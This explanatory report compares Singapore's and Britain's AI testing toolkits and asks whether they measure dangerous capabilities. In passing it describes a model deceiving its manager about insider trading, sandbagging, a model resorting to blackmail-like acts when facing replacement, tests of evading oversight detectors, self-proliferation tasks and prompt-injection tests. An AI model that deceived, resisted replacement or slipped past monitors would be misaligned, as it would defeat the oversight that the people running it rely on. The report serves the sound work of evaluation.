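# Why national AI testing toolkits rarely cover dangerous capabilities

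## What national testing toolkits are and what counts as a dangerous capability

A national AI testing toolkit is software, a set of test questions or a checklist that a government builds or sponsors so that others can test their own AI systems. Singapore and Britain have both released well-known toolkits that are free and voluntary. The claim at issue is that such toolkits mostly cover everyday faults: bias (the system treats some groups unfairly), poor explainability (nobody can follow how it reached a decision), poor robustness (it breaks under odd or hostile input) and harmful content such as hate speech. According to the same claim, few measure whether a model can deceive people, act on its own for long, or help somebody do serious harm.

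### Who tests what

The typical user of a toolkit is a company about to release an AI product to customers. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) for developers, testing teams, outside testers and compliance staff who work with products built on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind chatbots. The company runs the tests itself, normally just before launch, and sets its own pass mark, because a medical diagnosis app needs more accuracy than an app for general customer enquiries.

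Singapore's Ministry of Communications and Information said in *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022) that the country's first toolkit, AI Verify, set no ethical standards and could not guarantee that a tested system was safe or free of bias. The toolkit gave companies a common way to check their own claims about their systems and to show the results to business partners.

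A safety institute, by contrast, is a government body whose own staff test advanced AI models, usually a few of the most capable and often before release. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the British institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. It also argued that only governments can run tests bearing on national security, because those tests draw on very sensitive knowledge. The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) explained that staff cannot test every model, so they select those they estimate are most likely to have harmful capabilities, based on the computing power used in training and how widely the developer will make the model available.

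Such an institute is not a regulator. The British one does not declare any system safe and takes no responsibility for a company's decision to release. It keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the results, which means outsiders cannot run its tests as they can a toolkit's. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the British institute has no legal power to make companies hand over models and depends on their goodwill. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also works by voluntary agreement. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an essay on an OECD website, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI among the companies that have signed up.

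Inspect, the British institute's own testing software, doesn't fit neatly on either side of this divide. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) offered it to everyone from start-ups to foreign governments for scoring models' knowledge, reasoning and autonomous capabilities. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use it. So at least one state-built toolkit was never meant only for companies checking their products.

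### A model and the application built on it

Toolkit users and institutes also tend to test different things. A model is the trained program at the core of an application. An application, or system, is the product a customer uses, which combines one or more models with additions such as a chat window, instructions, filters and web access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with an interface and other parts. A company can also build an application, such as a customer service chatbot, on another company's AI, and firms that use toolkits are usually in this position.

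An airline might give its chatbot narrow instructions, no tools except access to booking records, and a filter that blocks unsuitable questions and answers. Tests of that chatbot can show whether it invents refund rules, but not what the underlying model would do for someone who had removed the filter and attached hacking software. Tests of the model alone will not catch the invented refund rules. In its Starter Kit, IMDA argued for testing applications because they affect citizens most directly, and noted that discussion had typically centred on testing models.

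### Deception, autonomy and misuse uplift

A dangerous capability is an ability of a model that could lead to severe harm, such as helping with weapons, breaking into computers or acting autonomously against its operators' wishes. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for measuring such abilities in language models, distinguishes this work from tests of "generic safety" and traces it to a proposal by Shevlane and colleagues for evaluating extreme risks. Phuong and colleagues later turned that proposal into working tests of hacking, self-proliferation (a model spreading copies of itself) and a model's reasoning about itself. *FUSE* also points out that nobody can say which capabilities are dangerous without a threat model, which is an account of who might do the harm and how. For example, help with a laboratory procedure is welcome in a hospital and becomes a dangerous capability only when the threat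 model includes somebody trying to make a weapon.

Lists of dangerous capabilities vary with the threats their compilers have in mind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, as well as psychological manipulation, deception, AI research and development, and unconstrained autonomy. Deception, autonomy and help with misuse matter most for this report.

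Bengio and colleagues define deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some goal. A chatbot that merely gets a date wrong misinforms someone without deceiving them, because the error serves no goal. In a demonstration that the UK AI Safety Institute showed at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Apollo Research set up a language model as a trader for a fictional company. The model had information that insider trading is illegal. Messages from a supposed employee warned that the firm might go bankrupt, and a supposed colleague passed on a secret tip about a merger. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time. When its manager asked whether it had inside information, it frequently denied it, and wrote in its private notes that admitting it would be worse. The institute cautioned that a single simulated case cannot show how often this would happen in real use.

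Autonomy is a model's ability to carry out long tasks with tools and little or no human help. A model set up to work this way, planning and acting over many steps, is called an agent. At the same summit the institute showed work by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, in which an agent was told only to steal the login details of a student who had volunteered as the target. In one run the agent made a plan, researched the student and drafted a convincing email, but failed to finish setting up a fake university website or an email account to send the message from. Those failures reflect what models could do in 2023. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Anthropic's Claude Mythos as an example of models' increasing ability to carry out cyberattacks on their own.

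Misuse uplift is how much more a person can do towards a harmful goal with a model than with ordinary tools such as a search engine. Early research by the UK AI Safety Institute found that models and web searches often gave people much the same information, but that in some cases a model could also coach them. A person whose attempt has failed can tell the model what went wrong and get advice on fixing it, which search results don't offer.

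An uplift study measures this by comparing people who have the model with people who do not. In an invented example, 20 of 100 novices complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task using a search engine, and 35 of another 100 complete it using the model as well, so the uplift is 15 percentage points. Uplift can also be negative, because models were often wrong, the institute noted, and could leave a novice worse off. Uplift cannot be calculated without the group that lacks the model. The institute and the security firm Trail of Bits once estimated how far language models help a beginner carry out a cyberattack, but they relied on experts' judgement and had no such group, so their result was an informed opinion about uplift rather than a measurement.

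### What a test can show

Suppose the worry is that a model could break into a company's network. Testers could check for this in several ways, and the results would mean quite different things.

In a capability test, the tester builds a practice network, gives the model suitable tools and tells it to get in. The aim is to learn what the model can do when it is made to try its best. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a similar philosophical definition, under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", and distinguishes having a competence from displaying it on a given occasion. A break-in shows that the model has the skill, but a failure is inconclusive. The model may lack the skill, or the tester may have written poor instructions, supplied the wrong tools or stopped after too few attempts. The model may also have performed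 below its ability, which Bengio and colleagues call sandbagging.

Elicitation means trying to rule out such explanations by drawing out the model's best performance, using better prompts, more tools, repeated attempts and extra software around the model (known as scaffolding). In 2023, the British institute's founding paper already listed evaluators' tendency to underestimate what systems can do among its research problems. Elicitation takes skill and time, which matters when comparing an institute's test with one that a company can run from a downloaded package.

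A propensity test measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. For example, a tester might give a model an ordinary office task with a deadline, leave a colleague's password where the model will find it, and record whether the model uses it. *PropensityBench* (2025) defines propensity as the likelihood that a model pursues harmful actions "if empowered". It gives models simulated versions of dangerous tools, applies pressure such as a shortage of resources, and records which tools the models pick. Because the tools are simulated, a model can show a tendency towards acts that it could not yet carry out in reality.

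Capability and propensity are hard to tell apart in practice. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes a system that communicates well but has little tendency to manipulate. Such a system may do badly at persuasion tasks, and a tester who saw only the score could mistake reluctance for inability. Apollo's trader is evidence about propensity, because the model could have told the truth. Testing whether a model could keep up a lie under determined questioning would measure capability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) holds that both need measuring, since a capability makes harm possible and the propensity to use it affects how likely the harm is.

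A refusal test takes far fewer resources. The tester asks for break-in instructions in many wordings and counts how often the model declines. This measures the model's safeguards but gives little evidence of what it could do if it complied. The count also depends on the wordings tried. The 2025 Singapore Consensus describes a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code, a flaw nobody discovered until after its release.

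A process check is a checklist question about an organisation's documents and procedures, such as whether the company has a written plan for testing its product against misuse by hackers. Nobody runs the model to answer it. IMDA describes the AI Verify Testing Framework as a process checklist, and one of its outcomes is that organisations regularly test for safety and possible harms. A company can meet that outcome fully, and its answer will still not show what the model can do.

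A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and red-teaming is a deliberate search for weaknesses by people or software. Either can test for bias or for hacking skill, so a toolkit that includes both may or may not cover dangerous capabilities. The UK AI Safety Institute uses sets of questions as a broad but shallow first look, then has experts probe wherever the scores indicate a possible problem.

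### From AI Verify to the international network

Singapore released AI Verify on 26 May 2022, six months before ChatGPT. The first safety institutes came in the autumn of 2023. *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a minister's letter to a House of Lords committee, dates the announcement of the British institute to 26 October and its founding paper to 2 November. The US government announced its institute on 1 November at the summit in Britain, according to the American National Standards Institute's *NIST Issues Call for Participants in New AI Safety Consortium* (2023).

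Britain released Inspect, a toolkit for newer models, on 10 May 2024. On 31 May, IMDA's *Singapore Launches Project Moonshot* (2024) presented a toolkit for language models. JST, Japan's science and technology agency, noted that AI Verify could not evaluate such models. Singapore had claimed in 2022 to have the first toolkit for testing AI "governance", and Britain had claimed in 2024 to have the first state-backed platform for testing AI "safety". Both claims can be true only if testing governance differs from testing safety.

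In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The British and American institutes both changed their names in 2025, the British one to the AI Security Institute (AISI). In December 2025 the Network also dropped "safety" from its name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

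Three questions remain. Is the gap in the toolkits real, given that Inspect exists? If so, why did governments leave these tests out? They may have had other problems in mind, found the tests too difficult or too sensitive to hand out, or given the job to institutes. And can anyone close the gap? The evidence consists of the toolkits' contents, reviews and founding documents, the institutes' published test results, and the record of what happened when governments met obstacles or tried to do more joint testing.

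## What Singapore's AI Verify measures

AI Verify is a good place to check whether the gap is real, because its makers have published the manuals along with the software. It consists of a program that runs tests on a model and a checklist that a company fills in with evidence about how it builds and supervises its AI. The two parts assess quite different things. Both are maintained by the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA.

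### What the software accepts

According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Toolkit*, the program tests fairness, explainability and robustness, but only in "traditional" machine-learning models. These learn from past examples to give one short answer per case: yes or no, one category out of several, or a number. The foundation's *AIVT 2.0 quick start guide* lists the supported types, which include logistic regression, decision trees, random forests and some neural networks. The user uploads the model as a file, along with a table of test cases (or a set of images) and the correct answer for each. The program runs the model on these cases and examines only its outputs. This method suits a bank's loan-approval model but not a chatbot.

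Singapore's toolkit packages existing, widely used open-source libraries, including SHAP for explainability and Fairlearn for fairness, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's 2023 analysis, *AI Verify*. IMDA added a guided interface and a summary report. Companies run the toolkit on their own computers, so they don't have to share their models or data.

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit*, a primer from the same year, stated that the program could not test generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content) and did not set a pass or fail standard. The program still cannot test generative AI. Singapore has worked around this with Project Moonshot, its separate toolkit for language models, and by extending the checklist to generative AI. The web page for AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* dates that extension to 29 May 2025.

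In October 2026 IMDA published a starter kit for testing agents. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reports that the kit came after agents had acted in unintended ways, and that it covers the tools an agent uses, the data it accesses and the decisions it makes. Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce* describes a four-step approach that begins with identifying risks and designing tests. The kit is closer to a test of autonomy than anything in AI Verify's own software, but it checks whether an agent stays within its job rather than how much it could do outside it.

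The Future of Privacy Forum reported that IMDA had left out pass thresholds because AI and the methods for testing it were changing so fast, and planned to add them later. The current checklist still has none for these tests. The company picks its own fairness metric, and for generative AI its own staff, such as the product manager and the risk team, decide whether the scores are acceptable.

### Fairness in a loan example

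Suppose a lender has records on 200 past applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from group B, and knows that 50 in each group were creditworthy. (The AI Verify Foundation uses a similar case in its tutorial, a sample credit file with gender and race as the sensitive features.) The lender runs its model on all 200, with these invented results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
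| Creditworthy | 50 | 50 |
| Approved | 60 | 42 |
| Approved and creditworthy | 45 | 35 |
| Approved but not creditworthy | 15 | 7 |
| Creditworthy but rejected | 5 | 15 |

The simplest fairness condition is demographic parity, under which the approval rate should not depend on the group. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning* puts it as an equation, which with G for the applicant's group reads:

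E[h(X) | G = g] = E[h(X)] for every group g

h(X) is the model's decision on an applicant with characteristics X, with 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, and E is the average. The left side is the approval rate within one group, and the right side is the approval rate overall. The lender's model approves 60% of group A, 42% of group B and 51% of everybody, so it fails the condition. AI Verify measures the difference between the two groups' approval rates, which it calls equal selection parity and which is 0.18 here. It also measures their ratio, which it calls disparate impact. The ratio is 0.42 divided by 0.60, or 0.70, so an applicant from B is 70% as likely to get a loan as one from A.

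Demographic parity takes no account of who can repay. If one group had far more creditworthy members than the other, a model that judged everyone perfectly would still fail. Equal opportunity avoids this problem by looking only at applicants who deserved a loan:

E[h(X) | G = g, Y = 1] = E[h(X) | Y = 1] for every group g

Y = 1 marks a creditworthy applicant. The model approves 45 of the 50 creditworthy applicants in A (0.90) and 35 of the 50 in B (0.70), so it wrongly rejects 5 in A and 15 in B. The equal-opportunity gap is 0.20. AI Verify's name for this comparison is true positive rate parity. Equalized odds, a stricter condition, also compares approval rates among applicants who were not creditworthy. The model fails this condition too, since those rates are 0.30 in A and 0.14 in B.

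Positive predictive value, a third measure from the same table, gives a different impression. It is the share of approved people who were creditworthy, which was 45 out of 60 (75%) in group A and 35 out of 42 (83%) in group B. On its own, this seems to favour group B. But the model applies a stricter standard to group B, so the few people it approves are safer customers.

The AI Verify Foundation says in its guide to fairness metrics that there are more than 20 and that no model can satisfy all of them at once, so a company has to choose. The guide offers a decision tree with three questions: whether fairness in this case means equal representation, few wrong predictions or many correct ones; which people's treatment worries the company most; and whether the decision depends heavily on the model. In the guide's example of a hiring model where a human makes the final choice, the answers lead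 to true positive rate parity.

A lender that lets the model decide alone would answer the last question differently. It would then compare the groups using the people the model approved rather than the people who were really creditworthy, and would see 0.75 and 0.83 instead of 0.90 and 0.70. Both pairs of numbers are correct, but only 0.90 and 0.70 make the 15 rejected customers in group B easy to see. The guide is also meant to help beginners choose between the false negative rate and the false positive rate, but it swaps their definitions.

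### Explaining and disturbing the model

The explainability tests show how much each piece of information about an applicant moved the model's prediction. The best known of them uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are features such as income and debt, and the payout is the gap between the model's average prediction and its prediction for this applicant. The Shapley value of feature i is:

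φᵢ = average of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] over every order in which the features could arrive

S is the set of features added before i, and v(S) is the model's average prediction when it is given only the features in S. The program fills in the missing features with values from a "background" dataset that represents the wider population.

Suppose a model uses two features, income and debt, to score applicants for approval. Its average score is 0.50 with no information about an applicant, 0.70 with only her income, 0.40 with only her debts, and 0.65 with both. Income adds 0.20 if it is included first and 0.25 if it is included after debt, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.225. Debt subtracts 0.10 if it is included first and 0.05 if it is included second, so its Shapley value is −0.075. The two values add up to 0.15, the difference between 0.50 and 0.65.

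AI Verify Foundation's *SHAP Toolbox* lets the user explain either a single case chosen at random or the whole dataset, and plots the results as a bar chart. The tutorial recommends 100 test cases because larger samples take longer. Two other methods in the program, partial dependence plots and accumulated local effects, show how predictions change as one feature changes. None of these methods shows the lender whether a reason is a good one. A tall bar for postcode shows that postcode strongly affects the model's predictions, but a person still has to check whether it is a proxy for race.

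To test robustness, the program alters the inputs and measures how far accuracy falls. AI Verify Foundation's *Robustness Toolbox* describes a "boundary attack", which adds a large amount of salt-and-pepper noise (on a photograph, this would look like black and white specks) until the model gets a case wrong. The attack then reduces the noise, bringing the case closer to the original while the model still gets it wrong. The user then compares accuracy on the original and altered cases. The lender's model gets 158 of the 200 original cases right, or 79%. If it got only 110 right after the attack, accuracy would be 55%, a fall of 24 percentage points. A separate test for image models applies corruptions such as blur.

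The foundation warns that the boundary attack was designed for images and that its results on tabular data should be treated with caution, so a lender shouldn't rely on that 24-point fall. The listed outputs are the two accuracy figures and the numbers of cases the attack did and did not alter. They don't include the amount of noise, so a model that a tiny change can fool may get the same score as one that only a large change can fool.

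Of the three kinds of test, this one is the most like a search for dangerous capabilities, because the program searches for the worst case. But it searches for inputs that make a model fail at its intended task, while a capability tester looks for harmful tasks that the model can do.

### Why a deception test does not fit

The fairness test requires a correct answer for each case, a group for each person and a single decision to count, none of which is available when testing whether a model could deceive.

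The lender's file has a column that shows, imperfectly, who was creditworthy, since lenders seldom learn whether the people they rejected would have repaid. No such column exists for deception, so somebody has to judge whether each false statement was a deception or a mistake. In Apollo Research's trading demonstration, the testers had to build the whole situation before they had anything to label. They could make that judgement because they had planted the insider tip themselves and could read the model's private notes.

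Comparing results across groups does not measure how often a model deceives people either. A tester could check whether a model lies more often to women than to men, and a gap would be a finding about fairness. But a model that deceived everyone equally would have a gap of zero, the best possible score.

AI Verify's fairness metrics also require one decision per case, which tests for dangerous capabilities don't always provide. The trading agent in Apollo Research's test carried out its deception over several steps, and no single step looks like deception without the others. The metrics are also averages over a set of cases, so one successful break-in out of 500 attempts would hardly change them, even though it might be the most important result.

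Outsiders can add tests to AI Verify, so in principle someone could write a plugin that tests for deception. They would have to supply nearly the whole test, including the scenarios, the simulated tools, a way of judging the transcripts and a connection to a language model. AI Verify's designers built it before ChatGPT, for models that classify and score, such as loan-scoring models, which cannot lie. The lack of deception tests is therefore weak evidence about what Singapore thought of them.

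### What the checklist covers

The AI Verify checklist has 106 checks under 11 principles, according to the AI Verify Foundation's web page. Seventeen checks concern safety, 14 security, 10 robustness and 9 human oversight, while only 6 concern fairness and 1 explainability.

Those figures seem to describe the generative AI edition. The full document, IMDA and AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* (2025), also covers traditional AI and contains 112 checks, including 11 on fairness and 2 on explainability. Fairness and explainability make up a small part of either list (7 of 106 checks or 13 of 112), while safety and security make up more than a quarter. The concentration on bias and explainability is therefore in the software, not the checklist. The checklist has also broadened since 2023, when the Future of Privacy Forum found no assessment method yet for security, data governance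 or the effects of AI on society.

The AI Verify document labels only 5 of its 112 checks as technical tests: two for fairness and one each for explainability, robustness and safety. The safety test is for generative AI, and its examples of harm are invented facts and toxic output. For the other 107 checks, a company answers yes, no or not applicable and points to documents, some of which record tests it has run by other means.

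AI Verify also uses the word "safety" broadly. Four of its 17 safety checks come under planning for faults, for instance by keeping a backup server, and two are about tracing where content came from. The 14 security checks are about protecting the AI system from attackers, and none is about whether the model itself could attack someone else's system. These checks cover staff training, suppliers, access controls, logging and the secure disposal of old data.

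AI Verify explicitly covers misuse. Under check 4.4.1, companies should provide evidence that they assessed, before deployment, whether people will misuse the model. The examples are offensive cyber capabilities and information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under check 4.8.1, companies should identify content that may break the law, including the same kinds of dangerous information, and install filters or other measures to stop the model producing it. Under two data governance checks, they should look for weapons-related material in their data. Companies should also have a written plan to halt development or deployment if a model poses unacceptable risk. The sections on weapons and hacking probably came in with the 2025 update. According to the AI Verify Foundation, IMDA mapped that update onto the Generative AI Profile of the US standards agency NIST.

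AI Verify covers dangerous capabilities more than the usual claim about toolkits suggests, but in little detail. The misuse assessment is one of five items in check 4.4.1, which is mainly about appointing someone to review the model after release. The document doesn't specify which tasks the model should attempt, how many attempts it should get, how to elicit its capabilities, or what level of skill would be too high. A company could meet the check with either a month of work by specialists or a two-page memo. Check 4.8.1 treats hacking and weapons as content to filter, so a company that satisfies it has described its safeguards but not what the model could do without them.

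Most of the companies that use AI Verify could not test for dangerous capabilities much better on their own. A retailer that builds a chatbot on another firm's model has neither the biologists nor the practice computer networks for a serious test, but it can ask its supplier. Several checks on models bought from outside have the company find out how the supplier assessed the model and collect documents such as model cards, the published summaries of a model's uses and limits. If the developer has tested for dangerous capabilities, its results may reach the checklist this way.

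AI Verify has less on autonomy. One heading under human oversight calls for control measures that reflect the "self-learning or autonomous nature of the AI system". Its three checks have the company define the human's role in controlling the system, arrange for people to review decisions when the model's uncertainty is very high, and install a way to detect unusual inputs. These are sensible for a system that is already running, but no check has the company measure how long or complicated a task the system can finish by itself. Without knowing that, it is hard to see how a company could decide how much supervision the system needs.

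No check concerns deception by the model. The closest ones concern the company's honesty. Companies should tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and may interview users to check for misunderstandings about what they are talking to. Where applicable, companies should also track cases where people treat the system as human.

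## What the language-model toolkits contain: Moonshot and Inspect compared

AI Verify's software cannot test a chatbot, which is enough to explain why it has no test of deception. Moonshot and Inspect do test language models, and Singapore and Britain released them three weeks apart in May 2024, so their contents are better evidence of what each government thought worth testing.

Both toolkits have public catalogues. AI Verify Foundation's *List of Datasets* had about 220 entries for Moonshot in November 2025, and the foundation's *List of Cookbooks* grouped Moonshot's tests into 18 collections in January 2026. UK AISI's *Evals*, the registry of tests that run on Inspect, had about 220 entries in June 2026. Moonshot's lists are several months older, so they may lack recent additions.

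This comparison sorts tests into eight categories. Four cover everyday faults: bias, harmful content, factual accuracy, and the security of the application (whether an outsider can hijack it or extract private data). The other four cover dangerous capabilities: hazardous knowledge, offensive cyber skill, autonomy and deception. The category depends on how a model earns its score, not on the subject of the question. A question about nerve gas tests for harmful content if the model scores well by refusing to answer, and for hazardous knowledge if it scores well by answering correctly. Tests of skills such as arithmetic and reading comprehension fall outside all eight.

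### Moonshot's collections

Moonshot is for developers, compliance teams and AI system owners, according to the OECD catalogue entry *Project Moonshot*. They can run ready-made benchmarks, add their own test questions, and attack their application by hand or with automated tools.

Four of the 18 collections test for harmful content, four for factual accuracy and three for security. Three more mix bias questions with other material, and four test general language and reasoning skills, such as understanding Tamil or summarising legal texts. None tests hazardous knowledge, hacking, autonomy or deception.

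Fifty of the 220 or so entries in the dataset list come from one family of bias tests, the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ) and its Chinese version. A question might describe an old man and a young man leaving a bank and ask which one forgot his PIN. With no further detail, the right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that picks the old man has relied on a stereotype. A second version supplies the missing detail, to check whether the model will give an answer that goes against the stereotype.

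Moonshot also has much local material that a foreign toolkit would be unlikely to include: 276 questions on Singapore's political history, public housing, transport and similar subjects; hate-speech tests in Singlish and other local languages; and statements that breach Singapore's law against online falsehoods. Ten language versions of one safety dataset, AnswerCarefully, exist because safety institutes needed them for joint testing.

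The security tests are mostly about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. One set of tests hides them in the body of an email, and another in the notes to a table. The model passes the email test if it summarises the email instead of obeying the hidden instructions.

### How Moonshot handles weapons

Three of the entries concern weapons of mass destruction, and all three come from MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks. Two belong to an early version of its safety benchmark, one with prompts from a typical user and the other with prompts from a malicious user. The third, from a later version, has 100 prompts about "indiscriminate weapons", a category that includes nerve gas, anthrax, and nuclear and radiological bombs.

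AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* describes the later test. Moonshot sends each prompt to the application and passes the reply to a second model, Llama Guard 2, which checks whether the reply enables, encourages or endorses making such weapons. The application gets a high grade if Llama Guard 2 classifies few replies as unsafe.

This procedure doesn't check whether a reply is correct. An application gets the same passing grade whether it refuses to help or tries to help but knows too little to say anything useful. For the MLCommons collections, the AI Verify Foundation treats a high refusal rate as a sign that the system is "performing very well" and a low one as a sign that it is unsafe.

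A few other entries cover related topics but don't appear to test dangerous capabilities. One is a security test that gives the model a code interpreter and scores it on resisting attempts to exploit the system. The questions on genetics and college biology come from ordinary exams. TruthfulQA checks whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, which may only show that the model is mistaken. AnswerCarefully has a section on "information hazards", but the AI Verify Foundation describes the dataset as questions about security, not as a test of scientific skill.

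A hacking test needs a practice computer for the model to attack, and nothing in Moonshot's dataset list supplies one. A test of hazardous knowledge would be easier to add. Moonshot already runs MMLU, an exam of 17,487 multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to computer science, and an exam on dangerous biology could use the same format. Singapore also knew about the subject. IMDA's recommended testing resources include a catalogue of language-model evaluations from 2023, the year before Moonshot's release, and one of the catalogue's five categories is "extreme risks". So neither the software nor ignorance explains why Moonshot has no exam on hazardous knowledge.

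### The five risks in Singapore's Starter Kit

IMDA's Starter Kit lists the risks companies should test for, and Moonshot supplies many of the tests. Version 1.0 of the kit, from January 2026, covers five risks: hallucination and inaccuracy, bias in decision making, undesirable content, data leakage, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. The draft IMDA put out for consultation in 2025 covered all of these except bias.

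IMDA calls these "the five most common risks from LLM apps that enterprises face". Selecting risks by how common they are leaves out rare disasters, however severe. The list includes weapons as a kind of undesirable content, in the same group as pornography and instructions for committing crimes. This is a sensible list for the airline chatbot in the first section, because invented refund rules are a daily concern for the airline, which almost never has to worry about nerve gas.

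IMDA recommends a stricter pass mark for output that would break the law or cause severe harm. Under this "hard gate", the application should produce no such output in the benchmark test. A perfect result on 100 prompts is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an application that fails on 3% of such prompts in the long run has about a 5% chance of passing (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). IMDA accepts that an application that passes may still produce such content in unusual cases.

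The Starter Kit is also more careful about refusals than Moonshot's documentation. IMDA lists the refusal rate as a widely used measure, but warns that an application can look safe merely because it refuses most requests. It therefore recommends testing whether the application still answers legitimate ones. XSTest, which is in both Moonshot and Inspect, tests this with 250 harmless prompts that a model should answer and 200 harmful ones for contrast.

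IMDA planned to add five benchmarks of its own to Moonshot from 2026. Three test knowledge of facts or law in Singapore and Southeast Asia, and two test for content that is harmful or illegal there. None would measure a dangerous capability. The January edition left agents to future work, and the October 2026 kit addresses them. AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* also has a governance framework for agents, updated in May 2026 with case studies, but it is guidance for organisations, not a set of tests.

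### What Inspect's registry adds

Inspect itself is a software framework that gives a model a task, supplies any tools it needs and scores the result. The registry lists tests already adapted to run on Inspect. Outside groups, including Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and university teams, designed many of them. Each entry shows whether the model only writes text or works as an agent in a sandbox, an isolated computer where it can run commands without affecting other systems.

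About a third of the entries are coding tests. The registry also has 14 entries under cybersecurity, 21 under safeguards and 6 under scheming, which means a model secretly working against the people in charge of it. The UK government hosts 39 of these 41 entries. Meridian Labs, a separate organisation, hosts the other two and most of the coding tests.

The test of hazardous knowledge is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity written by academics and technical consultants. The questions stand in for knowledge that would help somebody build a weapon, so the more a model answers correctly, the more worrying the result. But a model with a high score might still be of little practical use to an attacker, just as a student can pass a written chemistry exam and be incompetent in a laboratory.

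The registry includes hacking tests in which the model must break into something. Several use the "capture the flag" format from hacking competitions. The tester hides a short piece of text, the flag, on a practice machine with a security flaw. If the model reports the right text, it has either broken in or found some way to cheat, and no expert has to read the transcript to score it. Cybench has 39 professional-level challenges from such competitions. Google DeepMind's set has 13, covering web applications, databases and password cracking. In CVEBench, the model attacks web applications through 40 weaknesses found in real software.

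Only about half of the 14 cybersecurity entries test mainly offensive skill. The others include CTI-REALM, where the model writes rules for detecting intruders, SEvenLLM, where it analyses security incidents, and SecQA, a quiz on security principles.

By the rule used here, AgentHarm belongs mostly with harmful content, although it sounds like a test of dangerous capability. It gives an agent malicious requests involving cybercrime, fraud or harassment and tests whether the agent complies. It goes further than Moonshot's weapons prompts because the model has to act as well as write. An agent that refuses to write a threatening letter might still carry out the separate steps of a fraud.

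The registry's deception tests mostly measure what a model tends to do. MASK tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when pressed to lie, by comparing its answer to a neutral question with its answer when it has a reason to lie. If a model says in a neutral conversation that a product failed its safety trial, but writes that the product passed when acting as the manufacturer's press assistant, the mismatch is evidence of a lie. An accuracy test such as TruthfulQA cannot distinguish a lie from an honest mistake.

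Agentic Misalignment, another test of tendency, puts a model in a fictional company that is about to replace it and records whether the model resorts to something like blackmail. Fewer tests measure how well a model can deceive. In MakeMeSay, a model tries to get another model to say a codeword in conversation without making it suspicious. Google DeepMind's "stealth" tests measure whether a model can get around human oversight, for instance by producing output that an automated detector fails to flag.

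Google DeepMind's self-proliferation tests are the clearest example of an autonomy test. They are the tasks from Phuong and colleagues mentioned in the first section, in a form that anyone with Inspect can run. The ten tasks include setting up an email account, installing a model on a computer and using a digital wallet. A model would need such skills to copy itself and pay for its own computing.

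Many of the coding tests also count as tests of autonomy, because they give an agent a long task to finish by itself. In PaperBench, an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and MLE-bench uses 75 data-science competitions. Both were designed to measure useful work, but the Singapore Consensus lists the ability to do machine-learning research alone as a danger. Inspect therefore has more tests of autonomy than their names suggest.

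| What a good score requires | Moonshot, November 2025 | Inspect, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias: no stereotyping | BBQ in English and Chinese, WinoBias | BBQ, BOLD, StereoSet |
| Harmful content: declining | MLCommons prompts, toxicity and hate speech tests | StrongREJECT, AgentHarm |
| Factual accuracy: correct facts | MMLU, TruthfulQA, facts about Singapore | MMLU, TruthfulQA, SimpleQA |
| Application security: resisting attack | Prompt injection, jailbreaks, privacy | AgentDojo, b3, CodeIPI |
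| Hazardous knowledge: correct answers | None | WMDP |
| Offensive cyber skill: breaking in | None | Cybench, CVEBench, Google DeepMind's challenges |
| Autonomy: finishing long tasks | None | Self-proliferation, PaperBench, MLE-bench |
| Deception: honesty, or skill at deceiving | None | MASK, MakeMeSay, stealth tests |

So the usual claim about national toolkits holds for Moonshot but not for Inspect. Neither toolkit measures misuse uplift, though, because every test in the two catalogues runs on a model without human participants.

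### How refusal and capability can give opposite rankings

Suppose that testers give two models the same 100 requests for help with weapons, and then a multiple-choice exam on hazardous knowledge. The results are invented:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses weapons requests | 98% | 70% |
| Correct on the hazardous-knowledge exam | 85% | 30% |

X looks far safer on refusals but far more dangerous on knowledge. Both tests are working correctly, since one measures whether X refuses harmful requests and the other measures how much dangerous knowledge it has.

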